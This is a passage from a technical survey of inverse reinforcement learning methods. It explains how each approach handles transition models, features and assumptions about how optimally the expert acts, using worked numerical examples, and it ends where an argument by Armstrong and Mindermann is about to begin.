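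### Estimating the reward and the transition model together

A learner can also try to correct an error in the transition model instead of guarding against it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) observe that an expert's choices contain information about the dynamics. A walker who goes around a forest may dislike forests or may find it hard to keep a straight line in them. Recordings of the walk contain few transitions from inside the forest, so counting transitions gives a poor estimate of the dynamics there, which the learner needs to tell the two explanations apart.

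Their method distinguishes the true transition model $T$ from the model $T_A$ that the expert believes. It chooses the reward and both transition models to maximise

$$\sum_t\Big[\log\pi_{R,T_A}(a_t\mid s_t)+\log T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

summed over all the demonstrations. The first term is the probability of the expert's choices, which depends on the reward and on what the expert believes. The second is the probability of what happened next. The usual procedure estimates $T$ from the second term alone, then treats it as known and fits the reward. Joint estimation lets the choices revise the transition model too.

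The algorithm begins with an estimate from the recorded transitions. It then solves the soft decision problem, calculates how a small change in each reward weight and transition parameter would alter the Q-values, and adjusts all the parameters to make the demonstrations more probable. Every update requires solving the decision problem in full and running a second iterative calculation for the derivatives.

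Herman and colleagues tested the method on a satellite image divided into a grid. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise drifted to one side. In the forest, the probability of success was only 0.3. The reward's two features were image brightness, which favoured roads, and a marker for the goal. The learner estimated nine transition models, one for each direction in each type of terrain and one for staying put. Since all forest cells shared the same models, the learner could use a failed move in one forest cell to improve its estimates for the others.

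Joint estimation predicted the expert's behaviour better, and with far fewer demonstrations, than maximum causal entropy IRL and a related method, which both used transition models estimated from the recordings alone. Its transition model was also closer to the true one. The learned reward and transition model also gave better predictions when applied to a second satellite image.

The test conditions favoured the method. The learner knew which cells were forest, had exactly the two features that made up the true reward, and used the same behaviour model that had generated the data. None of the reported measures compares the recovered weights with the true ones, so the gain on the second image may come largely from the better transition model. Herman and colleagues also assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics, which makes $T_A$ equal to $T$. Because of this assumption, the method can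 estimate the same parameters from both recorded transitions and choices.

### When the expert is wrong about the dynamics

If the expert's beliefs may be wrong, we can no longer infer them from the recorded transitions, and we have to infer both the beliefs and the reward from the choices alone. In the gamble, an expert with $\beta=1$ would accept 62% of the time whether they believed $p=0.5$ and valued B at 2, believed $p=0.6$ and valued B at 1.5, or believed $p=0.9$ and valued B at 0.67.

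*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how this ambiguity affects a joint estimator. To make the expert's actions more probable, the estimator can raise the reward for those actions or change the assumed beliefs so that the actions seem to lead to better states. Each update does some of both. Without a prior or some other restriction on the reward and the beliefs, the estimator can't distinguish a truly high reward from an over-optimistic belief.

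A known reward can provide the missing restriction. Herman and colleagues report that Golub, Chase and Yu showed in 2013 that a learner that knows the reward can estimate the dynamics more accurately from behaviour. If the learner knows that B is worth 2 to the expert, an acceptance rate of 62% implies that the expert believes the probability is 0.5. The learner could then use that belief to infer an unknown reward in another task, provided the expert holds the same belief there.

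Separating belief from reward would be most useful when the expert's mistake hurts its performance. Suppose the ground by the pit is dry and the expert takes the detour only because the ground looks slippery. A learner that assumes the expert knows the ground is dry will again wrongly infer a penalty for walking next to the pit. A learner that recovers the false belief can assign the penalty to falling in, plan with the true dynamics and take the short route. Herman and colleagues suggest that their method could outperform an expert in this way, but the expert's beliefs were always correct in their experiments, so the experiments could not test this.

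## Recovering rewards without a supplied transition model

Herman and colleagues' learner estimates a transition model along with the reward. Other methods never write a transition model down. Papers usually call them "model-free", but the term covers four different situations:

- The learner can run any policy in a simulator and watch what happens. Baimukashev and colleagues worked this way, and so do adversarial methods such as AIRL in tests on simulated robots.
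- The learner acts in the real environment, as guided cost learning does with a robot arm.
- The learner has a fixed set of recordings in which someone took varied actions, good and bad. Relative entropy IRL can use such a set if the probabilities of the recorded actions are known. The offline estimators of 2025 also need varied actions, but they rely on the expert's own inconsistency to supply them.
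- The learner has the expert's recordings and nothing else. Compatible Reward IRL is meant for this case.

Of the four situations, only the first requires somebody to know the dynamics, because a simulator contains a transition model. The simulator still spares the learner some calculation.

### Estimating the normalizing term from samples

Maximum entropy IRL compares the expert's trajectories with all possible ones through the normalizing term $Z$, and computing $Z$ exactly takes the transition model. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the comparison from sampled trajectories instead. Their model gives a trajectory $\tau$ the probability

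$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{Q(\tau)\exp\big(w\cdot\phi(\tau)\big)}{Z(w)},$$

where $Q(\tau)$ is its probability under some baseline policy, such as random action, and $\phi(\tau)$ holds its discounted feature totals. The learner adjusts the weights until the expected totals match the expert's, within a tolerance that depends on the number of demonstrations.

Since $Q(\tau)$ depends on the transition model, the learner can't compute it. But suppose it has trajectories from a policy $b$ whose action probabilities it knows. Let $U(\tau)$ and $b(\tau)$ be the products of the action probabilities along $\tau$ under the baseline and under $b$. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. Apart from the tolerance, the gradient for weight $i$ is

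$$\hat\phi_i-\frac{\sum_\tau \rho(\tau)\,\phi_i(\tau)}{\sum_\tau \rho(\tau)},\qquad \rho(\tau)=\frac{U(\tau)}{b(\tau)}\exp\big(w\cdot\phi(\tau)\big),$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the expert's average. In the gamble from the previous section, if the baseline accepts half the time and $b$ accepts 80% of the time, every accepted gamble gets a factor of 0.5/0.8, whatever the chance of winning B. That chance affects only how many of the recordings end in B.

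Boularias and colleagues compared relative entropy IRL with a maximum entropy learner that first estimated a transition model from sampled trajectories. On a 50 by 50 grid where moves failed 30% of the time, the estimated model was poor, and the learner that used it missed the reward at the goal. Relative entropy IRL found a reward similar to the expert's from 10 demonstrations and 10 random trajectories. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, both methods did nearly as well as the expert. There, the model-based learner was given the possible next states and had to estimate only how often each action succeeded. Relative entropy IRL also needs a supplied list of features.

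The method also has a weakness when transitions are random, because the exponential factor makes every high-reward trajectory more probable, including those that reached high reward only by luck. Boularias and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier maximum entropy model they build on is an approximation in this respect.

The error can be large, as the gamble shows. Suppose the expert values A at 0, B at 2 and C at −1, and the gamble gives B or C with equal probability. At $\beta=1$ the expert accepts the gamble 62% of the time, so 31% of the recordings end in B and 31% in C. If the baseline accepts half the time, the model matches these frequencies only when B and C both have a reward of 0.5, which is the gamble's average value at the training odds. If the chance of B later falls to 10%, the gamble is worth −0.7 to the expert, but its learned reward is still 0.5.

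A learner with the correct transition model can't separate the values of B and C using this one choice either. But when both learners are given C's value of −1, this one recovers the correct value of 2 for B, while the relative entropy learner returns 0.07.

### Guided cost learning

Random sampling breaks down on long tasks. If success takes one particular sequence of 20 two-way choices, only about one random trajectory in a million contains it, and the estimate of $Z$ misses the trajectories that matter most. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, dealt with this by improving the sampling policy while learning the reward. They work with a cost $c$, the negative of a reward, which a neural network computes from the raw state. The network minimises

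$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}c(\tau_i)+\log\frac1M\sum_{\text{samples}}\frac{\exp(-c(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)},$$

where $q$ is the distribution that produced the samples. The first term lowers the cost of the demonstrations. The second raises the cost of the sampled trajectories, above all those that currently look cheap. The robot then adjusts its controller towards low-cost behaviour and collects new samples with it, so the samples gather where the second term needs them.

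When the batches of samples were small, the researchers had to add demonstrations to them. Otherwise the objective often had no minimum, because the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations if no sample was close enough to them to counteract this.

This method requires live interaction, and it does use a local model of the dynamics. To improve the controller, it fits a simple linear model to the latest samples, but this model is valid only near the robot's current movements. Two penalties also guide the cost that the network learns. One encourages the cost to change at a steady rate over time, and the other encourages it to fall throughout a demonstration, which suits tasks that consist of progress towards a goal.

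Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot that had to put a plate into a rack and pour almonds into a cup. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by guiding the arm. The table shows success rates. The last column is for a new controller trained with the learned cost function held fixed.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New controller, finished cost |
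|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the state | 0% | 0% | not tested |

On the pouring task, the learned cost function did much worse on new cup positions than the controller learned alongside it. Finn and colleagues say that for complex skills the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. Discarding the cost is reasonable if the aim is a robot that pours almonds, but it abandons the aim of IRL, which is to learn a reward that works elsewhere.

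### When adversarial IRL separates reward from dynamics

Adversarial methods replace the estimate of $Z$ with a classifier that tells the expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner, in a simulator or in the real environment, tries to fool it. AIRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, splits the classifier's score for a transition from $s$ to $s'$ into

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

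The intention is that $g$ will hold the reward and $h$ will absorb any potential shaping.

When training succeeds, $f$ equals the log probability of the expert's action. Under the soft behaviour model with deterministic transitions and a reward $r(s)$ that depends only on the state, this log probability is $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. So $g=r$ and $h=V$ is one solution. To see whether there are others, write $\delta=h-V$. Any solution must satisfy

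$$\gamma\,\delta(s')=\delta(s)+r(s)-g(s).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $s'$, so $\delta$ has the same value at every state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. If the sets of states reachable from different $s$ overlap in a way that links all the states, $\delta$ is constant everywhere, and $g$ differs from the true reward only by a constant.

The links can fail in ordinary environments. On a grid colored like a chessboard, an agent that has to move one cell at every step alternates between black and white cells. AIRL may then add a bonus to all the black cells, which can't change the agent's behavior because it has to leave them at once. In a new environment where the agent can stand still, the bonus may keep it on a black cell for no reason.

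Random transitions cause a more serious failure. In the gamble, the expert and the learner face the same odds, so seeing B rather than C doesn't help the classifier tell the expert from the learner. The best score is therefore the same for both outcomes, and if nothing follows them, AIRL gives B and C the same reward, as relative entropy IRL does.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, also say that AIRL's guarantee holds only for deterministic transitions. They add that adversarial methods determine the reward only up to changes that preserve the optimal policy, so they cannot predict behaviour in changed conditions. The second claim is correct if the reward may depend on the action, since $g$ can then absorb any shaping, but it is too strong for a state-only reward when transitions are deterministic and the states are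 linked.

### Features from the expert's own policy

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, CR-IRL, that has neither a transition model nor any way to try out actions. It also starts without a list of features. It builds them from a property of optimal policies: if a policy with parameters $\theta$ is the best of its kind, no small change in $\theta$ raises its return, so the gradient of the return $J$ is zero:

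$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)=0.$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expert's recordings are enough to estimate both $d$ and $\pi_\theta$, which leaves $Q$ as the only unknown. The condition is linear in $Q$, so the Q-functions that satisfy it form a subspace, and any basis of this subspace can serve as a set of features. CR-IRL proceeds as follows:

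1. Fit a parametric policy to the recordings by behavioural cloning.
2. Build a matrix with a row for each policy parameter and a column for each recorded state-action pair, using the factors that multiply $Q$ above. A singular value decomposition gives a basis $\{\phi_i\}$ of the vectors that this matrix sends to zero.
3. Turn each of these Q-features into a reward feature by subtracting its average over the policy's actions, $\psi_i(s,a)=\phi_i(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\phi_i(s,a')$, and make the results orthonormal.
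4. Treat each $\psi_i$ as a reward and compute the second derivatives (the Hessian) of the return. If the return falls whichever way the parameters change, keep the feature. If it rises whichever way they change, flip the feature's sign. Discard features with mixed results.
5. Weight each remaining feature by $\omega_i=-\mathrm{tr}_i/\|\mathrm{tr}\|$, where $\mathrm{tr}_i$ is the trace of its Hessian and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the list of all the traces.

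Step 3 avoids the need for a transition model. Recovering the exact reward from a Q-function requires subtracting the expected value of the next state, which depends on the transition model. CR-IRL instead uses potential shaping with the value function as the potential, which turns the reward into the advantage $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The advantage has the same optimal policies in that environment, and computing it requires only $Q$ and the policy. Steps 4 and 5 are necessary because the gradient is also zero where the return is at a minimum or a saddle point. Among the rewards that pass, the weights favour those that penalise departures from the expert's policy most heavily.

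Suppose a driver chooses among speeds 1, 2 and 3, and each choice affects only the immediate reward. The recordings show these speeds 25%, 50% and 25% of the time, and the fitted policy has a single parameter that shifts probability towards higher or lower speeds. The policy gradient multiplies the three Q-values by −¼, 0 and ¼, so it is zero when speeds 1 and 3 have equal Q-values. The vectors (1, 1, 1) and (1, −2, 1) are a basis for these Q-functions. Subtracting the policy's average turns the first into zero and the second into (1.5, −1.5, 1.5). Under that reward, shifting the speed either way would raise the return, so CR-IRL flips the sign. The resulting reward is positive for speed 2 and penalises the other two equally, although nobody supplied a feature for "speed is 2".

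The result depends on the policy having only one parameter. If the policy can give each speed any probability, the gradient is zero only when all three speeds have equal Q-values, and step 3 leaves nothing. An exactly optimal agent with that much freedom mixes only equally good actions. CR-IRL therefore needs a policy class too limited to remove the expert's variation, and this choice restricts the reward much as a feature list does in other methods. Metelli and colleagues show that with $k$ policy parameters the subspace of Q-functions has at least $\max(|S||A|-k,\,|S|)$ dimensions. They warn that many parameters may lead to overfitting.

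### Three tests of CR-IRL

In the Taxi problem, a driver on a 5 by 5 grid picks up a passenger and drops them off elsewhere. The reward is 20 for the drop-off, -1 for each step, and -10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. The fitted policy had 240 parameters, and the learner had 100 recorded trajectories. An agent trained on CR-IRL's reward learned to drive well in fewer iterations than one trained on the true reward, whether the expert was consistent or acted randomly 10% of the time. With the noisy expert, it also did better than a policy cloned directly from the recordings.

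Metelli's (2017) master's thesis, *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a longer account of the method and also tests its two parts, feature construction and reward selection, separately. When using the features CR-IRL had built, CR-IRL's second-order selection rule did better than maximum entropy IRL and a linear-programming method. The linear-programming method did best when 100 generic features were used instead. The second-order rule therefore seems to work well only with the features that CR-IRL constructs.

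The second test was a linear-quadratic problem, where the agent must bring a number $s$ back to zero through noisy corrections that average $Ks$. The true reward penalises $s^2$ and the square of the correction, and the best $K$ is −0.615. The learner had 20 trajectories. When the expert's corrections had little noise, training on CR-IRL's reward brought $K$ closer to the best value, and sooner, than training on the true reward. It also worked better than GIRL, an earlier gradient-based method that had the right squared features. GIRL recovered the true reward almost exactly, while CR-IRL's reward looked quite different and heavily penalised regions the expert hadn't visited. When the expert's corrections were very noisy, CR-IRL's $K$ ended up well away from the best value, though this hardly affected the return.

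The third test, Car on the Hill, used 20 trajectories from an expert that acted randomly 10% of the time. The agent trained with fitted Q-iteration, which doesn't use policy gradients. CR-IRL's reward again led to faster learning than the original reward and to better results than cloning, so its benefit isn't limited to policy-gradient algorithms, even though CR-IRL derives its features from the policy gradient.

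Fast learning is weak evidence that the method found the expert's preferences. An advantage function already includes the long-term consequences of each action, so an agent that trains on it hardly needs to look ahead. Part of the speed came from a penalty on actions outside the recordings. In the Taxi problem, these actions received the lowest reward in the recordings. In the linear-quadratic problem, half of the reward outside the recordings measured how close the agent stayed to them, and learning was slow and erratic without this component. Such a penalty makes the agent imitate the expert whatever the expert wanted. The comparisons also took place in the environments where the expert had acted, so they provide little evidence about transfer.

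CR-IRL's gradient condition either holds for a reward or does not. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, instead grade each reward by the gap between the expert's return under it and the best attainable return, with a smaller gap meaning a more compatible reward. This allows for slightly suboptimal demonstrations, but finding the best attainable return again requires some knowledge of the transitions.

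### The offline estimators of 2025

Economists have worked on a version of IRL since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, starting with John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. They attribute inconsistent choices to random variation in the agent's rewards. With the usual distribution for that variation, their equations match those of the maximum causal entropy model. Papers such as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) now treat the two fields together.

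In this model $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Substituting for $Q$ gives

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a].$$

The recordings supply $\pi$, but any function $V$ gives a reward that fits them, which is the ambiguity from potential shaping again. Kang and colleagues remove it by assuming that in every state the analyst knows the reward of one action $a_s$, the anchor. For that action the equation becomes

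$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_s],$$

which has exactly one solution. Once $V$ is known, the first equation gives the reward of every other action.

These equations help explain how the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) can recover a reward with a classifier and a series of regressions. With an anchor, for example, one could start from $V=0$, compute the right-hand side of the second equation for every recorded use of the anchor action, fit a regression to predict the result from the state, and repeat with the new $V$. A last regression would predict $V(s')$ from the state and action. The regressions replace the transition model because they estimate the average value of the next state without estimating the probability of each next state. The average reward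 of the actions in each state, if known, would work equally well as an anchor.

Kang and colleagues fit everything at once. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, which appeared earlier in econirl's benchmark, trains one network for $Q$ and another, $\zeta$, for the expected value of the next state. It solves

$$\min_Q\max_\zeta\ \frac1N\sum_{(s,a,s')}\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf 1_{a=a_s}\Big\{\big(r(s,a)+\gamma V_Q(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2-\gamma^2\big(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a)\big)^2\Big\}\Big],$$

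where $\pi_Q$ and $V_Q$ are the policy and value function that follow from $Q$. The first term fits the expert's choices, and the first square enforces the anchor equation using the next state that actually occurred. The learned reward is $Q(s,a)-\gamma\zeta(s,a)$.

The second squared term corrects for randomness in the transitions. Suppose the anchor action leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 10. At $\gamma=0.9$, even the correct $Q$ has an average squared error of 20.25, because no single prediction can match both outcomes. Without a correction, the algorithm could lower this error by making the two states look equally valuable. The variance of $V_Q(s')$ around its mean $\zeta$, multiplied by $\gamma^2$, is also 20.25, so subtracting it removes the distortion. With deterministic transitions, the correction is zero and GLADIUS doesn't need $\zeta$.

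Kang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the correct $Q$ with an error on the order of $1/\sqrt N$. They assume that the network can represent the true $Q$ and that its gradients meet a technical condition, which holds for sufficiently wide networks. The guarantee covers only states that the expert reaches. In those states, a soft expert takes every action with nonzero probability, but that probability may be very small. In a state with two actions, the expert takes the anchor action about once in 150 visits if its Q-value is 5 lower than the other action's, and about once in 22,000 if it is 10 lower. An exactly optimal expert may never take the anchor action.

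The anchor is also a substantial assumption about what the expert wants. Kang and colleagues point out that an arbitrary anchor still gives a reward with the right optimal policy, but this holds only while the transition model stays the same. Suppose the speeding driver also dislikes having police nearby, so driving slowly near them is worth −2 and speeding near them is worth −3. An analyst who sets the reward for driving slowly to 0 everywhere recovers 0 and −1. The driver can't avoid the police on the original road, so the mistake does no harm there. If there were a choice of routes, the driver would give up as much as 3 per decision for an empty road, but an agent with the learned reward would give up only 1.

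### Where the consequences of actions come from

All of these methods need evidence about the consequences of actions, and recordings of the walker who goes around the pit contain no evidence about slipping. In a simulator, the programmer sets how often slips occur, while a robot that explores the real path learns about slipping by falling into the pit.

Even a method that explains the detour correctly may recover a reward that depends on how slippery the ground was. At the start of the walk, the expected total reward is −7 for the short route and −4 for the long one, so the advantage of setting out on the short route is −3. An agent that uses the advantage as its reward will still take the detour when the ground is dry, although the short route is then better, with a total reward of −2.

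The problem remains even if the offline methods estimate the reward of each state and action exactly, as they aim to do. The step past the pit has a reward of −1 and a 10% chance of a fall, which adds −50, so its expected reward is −6. The correct figure is −1 on dry ground and −26 on ice, where half the walkers fall. An agent that keeps using −6 makes the same two mistakes as the learner in the previous section, taking the detour on dry ground and the short route on ice.

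The reward would carry over if it attached the penalty to being in the pit and left the chance of falling to the transition model. But if the penalty is the same whatever the walker does in the pit, the anchor action's reward has to include it, because the offline estimators infer only how other actions' rewards differ from the anchor's. The agent would also need to know the new chance of falling. Kang and colleagues say that an analyst can predict the effect of a changed reward from the old recordings, but that predicting the effect of changed transition probabilities requires estimating them and planning with an explicit model.

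## What the assumption of optimal behaviour does to constructed features

A learner with the right features and the right transition model can still recover the wrong reward if its assumption about how well the expert acts is wrong. Ng and Russell's linear program and FIRL, the method of Levine and colleagues, assume exact optimality. GPIRL, BNP-FIRL, Wulfmeier and colleagues' network and the offline estimators of 2025 assume noisy optimality, under which the expert makes mistakes, but less often the more reward they lose. CR-IRL assumes local optimality, meaning that no small change to the policy's parameters would improve the return, although a completely different policy might. None of these methods allows for systematic bias, where the expert makes the same mistake whenever the same situation occurs.

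When an algorithm assumes optimal behaviour, constructing features adds a source of error, because the algorithm can account for a demonstrator's mistake by adding a feature that rewards the mistake.

### A slip that becomes a feature

Suppose a driver passes ten junctions that are identical except for a post at each one, numbered from 1 to 10. The choice of road has no later consequences. The driver turns left at every junction except post 7, where he turns right in a moment of inattention. The component features record which road the car is on and the number on the post.

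FIRL's constraints require a higher reward for the left road at nine junctions and for the right road at post 7. No reward that ignores the post numbers can satisfy both requirements. If the required gap is 1, the first optimization gives the chosen road ½ and the other road −½ at every junction. The left roads then average 0.4 and the right roads −0.4, which is a sensible summary of what the driver wants. But an agent using those averages as its rewards would turn left at post 7, so the averages fail FIRL's check on behaviour.

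If the fitting step makes the left roads a leaf first, it then has to split the right roads on "post 7". The next optimization gives a reward of 0 to left roads, −1 to most right roads and 1 to the right road at post 7. The driver's one slip then has the highest reward, and an agent with this reward would seek out chances to repeat it. If the fitting step starts with the right roads instead, the slip leads to a penalty on turning left at post 7.

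A long list of components makes this more likely, and it also hides the warning that a persistent departure from the features would give.

A soft learner with $\beta=1$ can ignore the post numbers and look for the gap $g$ between the two roads that makes the ten choices most probable. It predicts a left turn with probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. The best fit sets this to 0.9, so

$$g=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=\ln 9\approx 2.2,$$

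and the learner needs no new feature.

The soft model doesn't rule the feature out, though. Under the gap of 2.2, the ten choices have a probability of $0.9^9\times0.1$, or about 0.039. Adding "right road at post 7" with a large weight and letting the general gap between left and right grow would raise this to almost 1, about 26 times as high. Plain maximum likelihood would therefore add the feature too. To keep it out, the learner also needs a prior against extra features, such as BNP-FIRL's, that outweighs this gain.

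### Demonstrations with random actions

BNP-FIRL did better than GPIRL and FIRL in Choi and Kim's noisy objectworld tests, where the expert slipped often, taking a random action 20% of the time and the best action otherwise. Choi and Kim first varied the number of 20-step demonstrations while keeping the number of colours at four, then varied the number of colours while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50.

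FIRL's poor performance is what we would expect from the junction example. The gap between BNP-FIRL and GPIRL is harder to explain, because both use soft models and did about equally well with optimal demonstrations. Choi and Kim conjecture that BNP-FIRL's likelihood is particularly robust to noisy behaviour, but they didn't test this separately. BNP-FIRL also averages over many sampled rewards, while GPIRL returns a single one. And the true reward in these tests consists of two conjunctions, the form BNP-FIRL's prior favours.

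Neither method's behaviour model describes this expert correctly. With five actions and one best choice, the expert takes the best action 84% of the time and each of the others 4% of the time, however much worse they are. A Boltzmann expert would choose slightly worse actions much more often than far worse ones.

### Which wrong behaviour models do little harm

Skalse and Abate, whose 2023 paper contains the theorems on transition models, also show there when a wrong behaviour model is harmless. With unlimited data, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers a reward with the right optimal policies if the expert takes every action with positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. The expert in the noisy objectworld tests meets this condition as long as it chooses evenly among equally good actions.

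Skalse and Abate found no comparably simple condition for the causal entropy model, which GPIRL uses. A causal entropy agent may prefer a suboptimal action if that action leaves more room to randomise later. This gives Choi and Kim's conjecture some support but doesn't settle it, because their learners had limited data and a reward that depended only on the state. Skalse and Abate's positive results largely still hold when the reward is restricted to a feature basis, but only if some reward in the basis can produce the expert's behaviour under the assumed model, which may not be the case if a feature is missing.

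Getting the optimal policies right is also a fairly low standard. Suppose three routes are worth 3, 2 and −10 to a driver who chooses at random 30% of the time and otherwise takes the best route. The driver takes the best route 80% of the time overall and each of the others 10%. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta=1$ infers that each of the others is worth $\ln 8\approx 2.1$ less than the best. If the best route closes, an agent with this reward is indifferent between the routes worth 2 and −10. To fit the driver's choices, a feature-building method would not need the feature that distinguishes those two routes.

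To rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann learner needs a Boltzmann-rational expert, but it can assume the wrong $\beta$. In the junction example, assuming $\beta=2$ halves the inferred gap to 1.1 and changes nothing else. The causal entropy model also allows an error in the weight on randomising, but no other error, if the ranking has to be right. The assumption of exact optimality allows no error, even when only the optimal policies have to be right.

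In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards. They remove differences due to potential shaping and redistribution over next states, scale what remains of each reward to length 1, and halve the distance between the two. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways.

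By this measure, the Boltzmann model keeps the error below a chosen threshold exactly when the expert acts as a Boltzmann agent would with a slightly different reward. An expert whose behaviour is close to the model's may not meet this condition. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any behaviour model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, arbitrarily small differences in the policy can correspond to rewards that are almost distance 1 apart.

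The reason is easiest to see when the expert is nearly indifferent between two actions. A Boltzmann agent that picks action a over action b 50.1% of the time values a slightly more, and one that picks it 49.9% of the time values b slightly more. Their rewards are at distance 1, but it would take about a million recorded choices to tell the agents apart reliably, and an agent that acts on the wrong reward loses only 0.004 per choice. The distance doesn't reflect how small this loss is because it scales every reward to the same length. The problem mostly goes away when the expert has a clear preference. If an error in the data changes the frequency of left turns from 90% to 88%, the inferred gap in value falls from 2.2 to 2.0.

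The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often large errors occur. The same is true of another result in the 2024 paper, which contradicts what its authors had earlier expected about nearly correct transition models and discount factors. If the reward may depend on the next state, an arbitrarily small mismatch in either the transition model or the discount factor can put the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one.

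Skalse and Abate also discuss a 2022 analysis by Hong and colleagues, which measured error by the ordinary distance between rewards. That distance can be large for two rewards that rank all policies identically and tiny for two that rank them in opposite ways. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true in IRL. In 2020, Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied a learner that is wrong about which options the person was choosing from, and showed that the consequences can be catastrophic.

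### Experts who are only locally optimal

Some experts regularly take actions that aren't the best ones. A skilled driver, for example, may execute every turn perfectly and still follow a poor route. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) presents a method for such experts, which requires only that no small change to the demonstrated actions would have earned more reward.

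They start from the maximum entropy model, where the normalizing term $Z$ is now an integral over all possible sequences of actions. To avoid considering every alternative, Levine and Koltun approximate the total reward of a sequence near the demonstration by a quadratic function, using its gradient $g$ and its matrix of second derivatives $H$. The integral then has a closed form, and the log probability of the demonstration is approximately

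$$L=\tfrac12\,g^\top H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi,$$

where $d$ is the number of action variables. With a single action and curvature $H=-h$, this is $-g^2/2h+\tfrac12\log h$ plus a constant. A reward scores well if the demonstration is at the top of a peak, where $g=0$, and if the peak is steep, with a large $h$. A higher peak elsewhere makes no difference.

Assuming only local optimality protects the learner from one of the errors in the pit example. Small changes to the long route don't turn it into the short one, so the learner doesn't have to account for the detour and won't add a mistaken penalty for walking next to the pit. But it also can't infer from the detour that the walker is afraid of falling in. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method doesn't use global optimality when the expert's behaviour is globally optimal, and that other methods can then learn more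 from each demonstration.

They tested the method on a plane where the reward had a central peak surrounded by four pits. The learners had 4 to 64 demonstrations. The researchers produced globally optimal demonstrations by solving the task on a fine grid, and locally optimal ones by improving a random sequence of actions until no small change helped. They scored each learned reward by the return lost along globally optimal paths from 32 new starting points.

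Both versions of their method, one with a linear reward and one with GPIRL's Gaussian process, converged to the correct policy from either globally or locally optimal demonstrations. Standard maximum entropy IRL did not converge to it from locally optimal demonstrations, however many it had. Part of this shortfall came from having to discretize the plane and the actions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of assuming global optimality.

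Levine and Koltun also had people drive a simulated car in three styles, and compared the learned driving with held-out recordings. This test has no true reward to compare with. For the aggressive style, the learned driving averaged 158.1 km/h and the human driving 158.2 km/h. The match was worse for the tailgating style, where the learned driving averaged 97.5 km/h and the human driving 115.3 km/h, although the learned car spent most of its time close behind other cars.

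The method still requires a model of the dynamics, which it treats as deterministic. It also requires features with derivatives, so it is poorly suited to most feature construction. The feature "within two car-lengths of a police car" jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so its derivative is zero everywhere else and small changes to the actions give the learner no information. The conjunctions that FIRL and BNP-FIRL build are all of this kind. The Gaussian process version can combine smooth features nonlinearly, and on a simulated two-joint arm it was the only method that learned the reward from the position of the hand alone.

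### Mistakes that repeat

If the driver passes each of the ten junctions ten times, and turns right every time at post 7 and nowhere else, the overall rate of right turns is still 10%. But adding a feature for post 7 and letting the general gap grow now makes the choices up to $26^{10}$, or more than a hundred trillion, times as probable, so the learner will add the feature under any reasonable prior. This is correct if the driver wants to turn right there. However, if a misleading sign at post 7 fools the driver every time, the learner mistakes an error for a preference, and more data makes it more confident in that mistake.

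*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student wanted to finish but underestimated the work. A noisy-optimality model cannot represent this because it treats errors in either direction alike. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. A learner that models the student as valuing short-term rewards too highly may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

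A bias can even reverse the sign of a feature. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that discounts the future inconsistently and knows it. The agent expects to give in to a smaller reward if it passes one on the way to a large reward, so it takes a longer and more dangerous path to avoid the smaller one. A learner that assumes optimality could explain this detour perfectly with a penalty on being near the smaller reward, even though the agent likes that reward.

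### The argument that simplicity isn't enough

It might seem that a learner could infer the biases along with the reward and choose the simplest explanation of both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails. Their argument has seven steps:

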